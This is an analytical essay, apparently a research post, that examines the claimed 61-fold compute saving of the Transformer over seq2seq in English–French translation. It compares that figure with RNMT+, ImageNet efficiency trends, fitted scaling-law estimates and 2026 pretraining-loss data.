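Word pieces solve the same problem more thoroughly. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, the word-based version scored 37.90, even though it already copied unknown words from the source, and the version with 32,000 word pieces scored 38.95. The gain is not very robust, since a version with 16,000 pieces scored only 37.60. Word pieces also reduce arithmetic. Seq2seq did 140 million multiply-adds per French word, 80 million of them to score its 80,000-word vocabulary. With 32,000 entries, scoring would have taken 32 million, for a total of 92 million. The smaller vocabulary therefore accounts for about half (on a logarithmic scale) of the Transformer's 2.3-fold advantage in arithmetic per word, though word pieces also make sentences longer, which offsets part of this reduction.

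Researchers were already using attention with LSTMs by 2014. For English to German, *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reports a gain of 2.8 points from giving the decoder access to all the source words, and 1.3 more from feeding each attention result into the next step. Attention added only 1.4 points to the deep network of Zhou and colleagues, which scored 37.7 with it.

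Depth helped that network more than attention did. Without attention, Zhou and colleagues beat the best earlier single LSTM, the six-layer one with 31.5 points, by 4.8 points with the same amount of data and the same French vocabulary. They mainly credit their 16-layer design, which has shortcuts that carry signals past the recurrent steps, but they also changed the optimiser and other details. The Transformer has similar shortcuts around every attention step and every small network.

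The optimiser is the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters. Seq2seq used plain stochastic gradient descent, which applies one step size to all parameters, while the Transformer used Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Zhou and colleagues found Adam and two similar methods much faster than the plain method. The GNMT team found the same early in training, but Adam alone gave a worse final result than Adam followed by the plain method. The early advantage matters here because the Transformer passed 34.8 early in its run, but neither team expressed that advantage as a factor.

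Vaswani and colleagues tested two other training methods on German development data. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, added 1.2 points. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less certain of the correct word, added 0.5. GNMT also improved the search for the best translation by correcting for sentence length and skipped source words, which raised its score on development data from 30.3 to 31.4 without further training. The Transformer also used a length correction, while seq2seq simply kept the most probable sentences.

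These gains can't be added together. For instance, GNMT's search corrections helped much less after reinforcement learning, because both fix some of the same errors.

### A recurrent network with the newer techniques

A better test gives the newer techniques to a recurrent network and trains it alongside the Transformer. Chen, Firat and colleagues ran this test at Google in *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018), with two of the Transformer's inventors on the team. Their network, RNMT+, has six LSTM encoder layers, which read the sentence in both directions, and eight LSTM decoder layers. It takes multi-head attention from the Transformer, along with layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. It also uses Adam, dropout, label smoothing and synchronous training, in which all the GPUs finish a batch before the parameters change.

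All models used the same software, the same 36.3 million sentence pairs and the same 32,000 word pieces. The team trained each one until its score stopped rising and averaged the test score over 21 evaluations. The forward operations are calculated for sentences of 50 tokens in both languages.

| | Transformer (base) | Transformer (big) | RNMT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, English–French | 39.43 | 40.73 | 41.00 |
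| Forward operations per sentence pair | 6.2 billion | 31.2 billion | 28.1 billion |
| Passes through the data | 20.7 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| GPUs | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Hours | 90 | 120 | 120 |
| Sentence pairs per second per GPU | 160 | 50 | 30 |

Multiplying the forward operations per sentence pair by three, then by the number of sentence pairs and the number of passes over them, gives 2.8 × 10^19 FLOPs for the big Transformer and 2.6 × 10^19 for RNMT+, a recurrent network. RNMT+ scored slightly higher with about 8 percent fewer operations, but it took twice as many GPU-hours, 3,840 against 1,920, although the speeds per GPU imply a ratio of about 1.7. On German it also scored higher, 28.49 against 27.94, with about 18 percent fewer operations and two thirds more GPU time. The Transformer's only advantage over RNMT+ in this test was that it performed more operations per GPU-hour.

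Chen and colleagues also removed the techniques one at a time. RNMT+ lost 0.7 points without label smoothing, 0.6 without multiple attention heads, and 1.3 without synchronous training. Neither network trained stably without layer normalisation. When they combined the architectures, a Transformer encoder with an RNMT+ decoder scored 41.12, while the reverse combination scored 39.92. Self-attention therefore seems better for encoding the source sentence, and recurrence for generating the translation.

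The experiment compares large networks at the end of training, when they score near 41 points, so it doesn't settle how they compared at the seq2seq score of 34.8. There is no published record of when each network passed that score. RNMT+ also had no small version to compare with the base Transformer, which produced the 61-fold saving and does about a fifth of the arithmetic per sentence. A recurrent network of that size might have learned more slowly or more quickly. Because RNMT+ uses attention too, the experiment compares recurrence with self-attention and doesn't measure how much of the gain over seq2seq, which had no attention, came from adding it.

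The saving also depends on which Transformer is compared. The big model in this test had 375 million parameters, while the 2017 version had 213 million, partly because the newer model's small networks were twice as wide. By the operation count, the 2017 version used 9.4 × 10^18 FLOPs in its fixed training run. Assuming 30 tokens per sentence, RNMT+ needed about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOPs to reach a similar score. That would be a 1.7-fold saving, although the two teams scored their models differently.

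At 41 BLEU, then, replacing recurrence with self-attention cut the number of operations by a factor of less than two, and possibly not at all. Unless the gap was much wider at 34.8 BLEU, most of the 61-fold saving came from dropping the five-network ensemble, handling rare words differently, adding attention, and using a larger dataset and better training methods. Several of these changes were available to builders of recurrent networks before 2017.

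### Comparing BLEU scores

BLEU scores from different papers are not directly comparable, though all of these comparisons treat them as if they were, because scoring programs differ in how they split text into tokens, for example at apostrophes and hyphens. Sutskever and colleagues used a script called multi-bleu to score text they had already split, while the official 2014 evaluation scored ordinary text. The best system of Luong and colleagues scores 37.5 by the first method and 36.6 by the second. The gap is twice as large for the model in *Scaling Neural Machine Translation*, whose translations score 43.2 by the first method and 41.4 by the second.

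The seq2seq and Transformer scores were computed with different scripts. Chen and colleagues note that the Transformer team used mteval, which splits the text again before counting. Chen's team found that clean-up steps such as standardising punctuation raised the score by about 0.6, and left them out of their own results. It is unknown which script produced the unpublished learning curve behind the 20 percent figure, so the Transformer may have matched seq2seq somewhat earlier or later than that figure suggests.

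Even if the same script scored both, two systems at 34.8 could differ in which words they translated well. Luong and colleagues counted an average of 1.33 unknown words per French test sentence with a 40,000-word vocabulary. Seq2seq had twice that vocabulary and so fewer unknown words, but it still lost points on names and rare terms, and needed to score higher on common words to reach 34.8. A Transformer stopped at 34.8 could spell out the names and would have made more of its mistakes elsewhere.

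## How the estimate compares with other measurements of algorithmic progress

Hernandez and Brown calculated efficiency factors for translation, image recognition, the board game Go and the video game Dota 2, and found the largest saving in translation.

| Older system | Newer system | Task | Factor | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | EfficientNet | ImageNet | 44 | 7 years | 16 months |
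| ResNet-50 | EfficientNet | ImageNet | 10 | 4 years | 17 months |
| Seq2seq | Transformer | English–French | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Go | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five, second training run | Dota 2 | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

The paper's own table gives the first period as six years, but its text says seven, which fits the doubling time better.

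### Image recognition and games

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The target in the first row is the accuracy of AlexNet, whose five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of the test photographs. For this task, Hernandez and Brown trained networks themselves. They used about a dozen later designs, mostly from public re-implementations, with nearly the same settings. For each network, they multiplied the FLOPs per photograph by the number of photographs it had processed when it matched AlexNet's accuracy.

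The ImageNet trend is much stronger evidence than the translation figure. The successive record-holders needed 4.3, 11, 21, 25 and 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so an error in one of them would barely change the trend, though an error in AlexNet's own compute would shift them all. All the networks were trained on the same photographs, and the results show where each gain came from. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet and half as much arithmetic per pass. GoogLeNet, the first to beat AlexNet, did over twice as much arithmetic per pass but needed 11 times fewer passes. The translation figure compares only two systems, trained on different data, and relies on one reading from an unpublished curve.

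Even when networks are retrained, small choices in training can change the measured efficiency. At first, many of the networks reached AlexNet's accuracy in exactly the 31st pass through the training data, when the standard schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. Replacing the sudden cuts with a smooth decline often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful change in final accuracy.

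The doubling time can also depend on the target chosen. Hernandez and Brown were surprised to find similar doubling times for two accuracy levels, 16 and 17 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found much larger differences in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They estimated that the compute needed to get 60 percent of first guesses right halves every 7.7 months, compared with every 5.4 months for 84 percent and every 0.67 months for 88 percent. Translation has only two targets to compare, and the doubling time is six months for the seq2seq score and four months for GNMT's.

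The Go and Dota factors each come from one research group improving its own system over a year or less, and Hernandez and Brown warn that such rates belong to a different regime. If Dota's 25-day doubling time held for a year, the factor would be about 25,000.

### Effective compute and the gain before the baseline

Translation also supports a larger claim in the same paper. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two and got a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective compute", meaning how much more compute 2012 methods would have needed to match the systems of 2018.

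The factor of 25 comes from image recognition, but the largest training runs of 2018 were mostly for games and language. Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low for those tasks, partly because translation had improved by a factor of about 60 in only three years. Training efficiency had already improved 8-fold in Go and 5-fold in Dota, so further gains of 3-fold and 5-fold, respectively, over five years would bring both to about 25.

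Even if we count only one LSTM, the translation result implies that efficiency doubled every ten months, faster than the 16 months for images. But one pair of systems is little evidence of how far above 25 the true number might be.

Hernandez and Brown had another reason to expect an underestimate. Their method measures progress only after some system first reaches a score, so it misses the earlier progress that made the score reachable. They suggest that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing network, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute. For new capabilities in general, they think the gain their method misses might be 100-fold or more.

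They include seq2seq among these new capabilities, but it fits the argument badly. The best system of 2014 used older statistical methods and scored 37.0 on the same test, 2.2 points above seq2seq. Seq2seq was new as a neural network that could translate whole sentences by itself. Nobody has published how much compute the statistical system needed, so seq2seq may have used less or more.

### From pairs of systems to fitted trends

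Later researchers mostly fitted a formula to many published results instead of comparing pairs of models. The formula relates performance to network size, the amount of data and the date. Erdil and Besiroglu used this method for image recognition and found that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every nine months.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the approach to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Their formula is

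L = E + (A / N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text and Y the year of publication. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Without the two exponential terms, this is a standard scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as networks and datasets grow. The exponential terms make a network of fixed size behave as if it grew every year, and do the same for the data. (The preferred version drops E, which the data could not pin down.)

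The compute needed for a given loss then halves every T months, where

1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D, with T_N = (α/a) · ln 2 and T_D = (β/b) · ln 2

once the time units match. The rates add because training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. Ho and colleagues got a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over three years that is a factor of about 20, with a range from 6 to 256. The translation figure of 61 falls inside that range, but so does every alternative from 12 to 184 calculated above, so the trend can't help to choose between them.

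Fitting a formula to a dataset of models doesn't require any two of them to have the same score, which removes a big problem with the translation comparison. But the formula assumes that progress is smooth and that an improvement saves the same share of compute in small and large models. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents α and β change over time, and these fitted the data about equally well. Their extrapolation gives a 22,000-fold saving between 2014 and 2023, but they point out that no comparison within their data shows a saving of even 10,000-fold.

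Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises the separate problem that developers choose how much compute to use partly based on aspects of algorithm quality that are missing from the data. If teams with better methods also use more compute, the fit attributes some of the methods' gains to compute and understates algorithmic progress, whereas if those teams use less compute, the fit overstates it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, interpret this objection as possibly reducing the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

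Estimates from benchmark scores aren't more precise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses later models that match earlier ones with less compute to estimate rates of algorithmic progress, and the estimates vary very widely. It lacks the data to check whether the savings depend on scale.

### Savings that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tested that question directly, by training LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size as language models. All were small, with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. They learned from the same web text, split into the same word pieces, and the team tuned the learning rate separately for each type. After subtracting 1.9 for the loss that no model can remove, the results of the best runs followed two simple curves:

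- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

C is the training compute in FLOPs. The Transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows, and its advantage over the LSTM widens. Setting the two curves equal shows that the efficiency factor grows with the LSTM's compute to the power of 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, so the factor nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in that compute. At a remaining loss of 3.4, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At 2.5 it needed 29 times less, and extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

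This kind of saving depends on scale. Most of the later changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as new activation functions and position encodings, left the exponent almost unchanged. They estimate a total saving of 3,360-fold over LSTMs at the compute levels of 2023, and 88 percent of it (on a logarithmic scale) comes from two scale-dependent changes, the switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between larger networks and more data. Spread over 2012 to 2023, the total saving amounts to a doubling every 11 months.

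The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, so small errors in the exponents can change the total substantially. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while holding the loss measured at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

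If savings do depend on scale, the rate of progress depends on the system chosen as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers of one design, each trained with more compute than the last. They assume this design needs half the compute of an ordinary Transformer at any scale. Compared with LSTMs, the series appears to improve its efficiency by about 63 percent a year, even though the design never changes. The saving over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, so the rate of progress relative to them is zero. The six-month doubling time in translation is also relative to seq2seq, and might not appear against a stronger reference.

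*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the evidence for this conclusive and gives an extreme example, C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. In this example, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them, so if T stopped growing, capability would level off at T².

The measured saving therefore depends on the scale of the comparison. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOPs in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOPs to match the new model, the saving is about threefold. The company could instead use the new methods to train a model with only 10^25 FLOPs. If the old methods would need 2.5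 × 10^25 to match that smaller model, the saving is 2.5-fold. The translation comparison uses the old score as its target, so it measures the saving at the smaller scale. At 41 BLEU, the Transformer's saving over seq2seq could be much larger than 61-fold, or seq2seq might never have reached that score.

### Why a second figure near 60 is not confirmation

Gundlach and colleagues compare their estimate of a 77-fold gain from LSTMs to Transformers with two earlier estimates. Sanderson and colleagues (2025) found a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10^19 FLOPs, and Gundlach and colleagues credit a 60-fold estimate to Ho and colleagues. These estimates and the 61-fold saving in translation appear to agree.

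The figure of 60 is probably the 61-fold saving in translation. Ho and colleagues estimate the Transformer's contribution at 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. In the same passage they quote the translation saving as an example, and it is the only number there close to 60. If the 60 came from that example, it adds no independent evidence.

The figure of 77 is independent, but it compares losses on web text rather than BLEU scores. Both types of network in that experiment had the same data, word pieces and optimiser, so the gap comes mostly from the architecture and later refinements to it. The 61-fold figure for translation also reflects three times as much data, a different vocabulary, a different optimiser and an ensemble of five models.

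The match depends on counting the compute of all five networks in the seq2seq ensemble. Scaling the measured gaps with the two curves gives a factor of roughly 50 to 60 for an LSTM trained with that total, 1.1 × 10^19 FLOPs. But the LSTMs in the experiment were single networks, and for one trained with 2.2 × 10^18 FLOPs, like a single member of the ensemble, the curves give 30 to 40. The corresponding figure in translation is a lower bound of 12, which could still be consistent with 30 to 40 but is too loose to be useful evidence of agreement. RNMT+, a recurrent network with attention, matched the big Transformer at a larger scale with about the same number of operations, so a wide gap for plain LSTMs doesn't apply to recurrent networks in general.

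Evidence from translation also suggests that architecture may not change the scaling exponent much. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) measured how quickly translation loss falls as the number of training sentences grows. Replacing part of the Transformer with an LSTM barely changed the exponent. A slightly worse architecture could therefore match a better one by training on a fixed multiple of the data, however large the dataset. If compute behaved the same way, the saving would be a constant factor, which is an implicit assumption of the 61-fold estimate.

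Their result doesn't contradict the language-model experiment, because the network they tested was a hybrid that kept some of the Transformer, and they varied the data rather than the compute. A pure LSTM might still fall further behind as both the network and the dataset grow. Training seq2seq-type networks and Transformers of many sizes on the same sentences would settle the question for translation, but nobody seems to have done this.

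### The rate in 2026

The most direct recent counterpart to the ImageNet study is *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which covers 2019 to 2025. It paired each year's published model design with every year's public training text and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOPs, about what the larger translation systems used. The models were scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they amount to about 44-fold in six years, or a doubling of efficiency every 13 months.

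That is half the rate estimated for translation, and most of the gain comes from better training text rather than better network designs. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from poorer text. They also think that better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, an effect that a small experiment can't show.

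The newest evidence on the largest models is about loss. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the loss, also called log-perplexity, of 13 OpenAI models before any reinforcement learning, measured on code that OpenAI had held back from training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. On these lines, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

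This doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses the same methods with more compute. Calculating an efficiency factor would require each model's training compute and the scaling curve. With the Transformer exponent of 0.093 from the small language models, a fall in loss of 0.1 is equivalent to using about three times as much compute if the removable part of the loss was 1.0 beforehand, and 11 times as much if it was 0.5. Neither number separates the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more chips.

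A plausible explanation is that larger scale and newer research arrived together. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum commenter gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then did so while also applying two years of accumulated research. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this account. Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurement, because the models split text into tokens differently and the held-back dataset is small, but thinks the acceleration is probably real.

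Loss also leaves out much of recent progress. In December, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, and pointed out that loss doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. The sharp break in OpenAI's loss data doesn't appear in broader capability indices. METR researchers hypothesize that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

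Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives an efficiency factor of the same kind as the translation comparison, though the company is describing its own product. It reports that Magic's model matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese model with public weights, using about 50 times fewer FLOPs. The factor was 48 on private code, 45 on research papers and 127 on mathematical reasoning. Against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it was 47, 35 and 15 respectively. The choice of baseline could inflate these numbers much as it did for seq2seq. Developers often train a model well past the point that gives the lowest loss for the compute, because a smaller network trained for longer is cheaper to run. A model trained only for low loss can then match it with far less training compute, even with the same algorithms.
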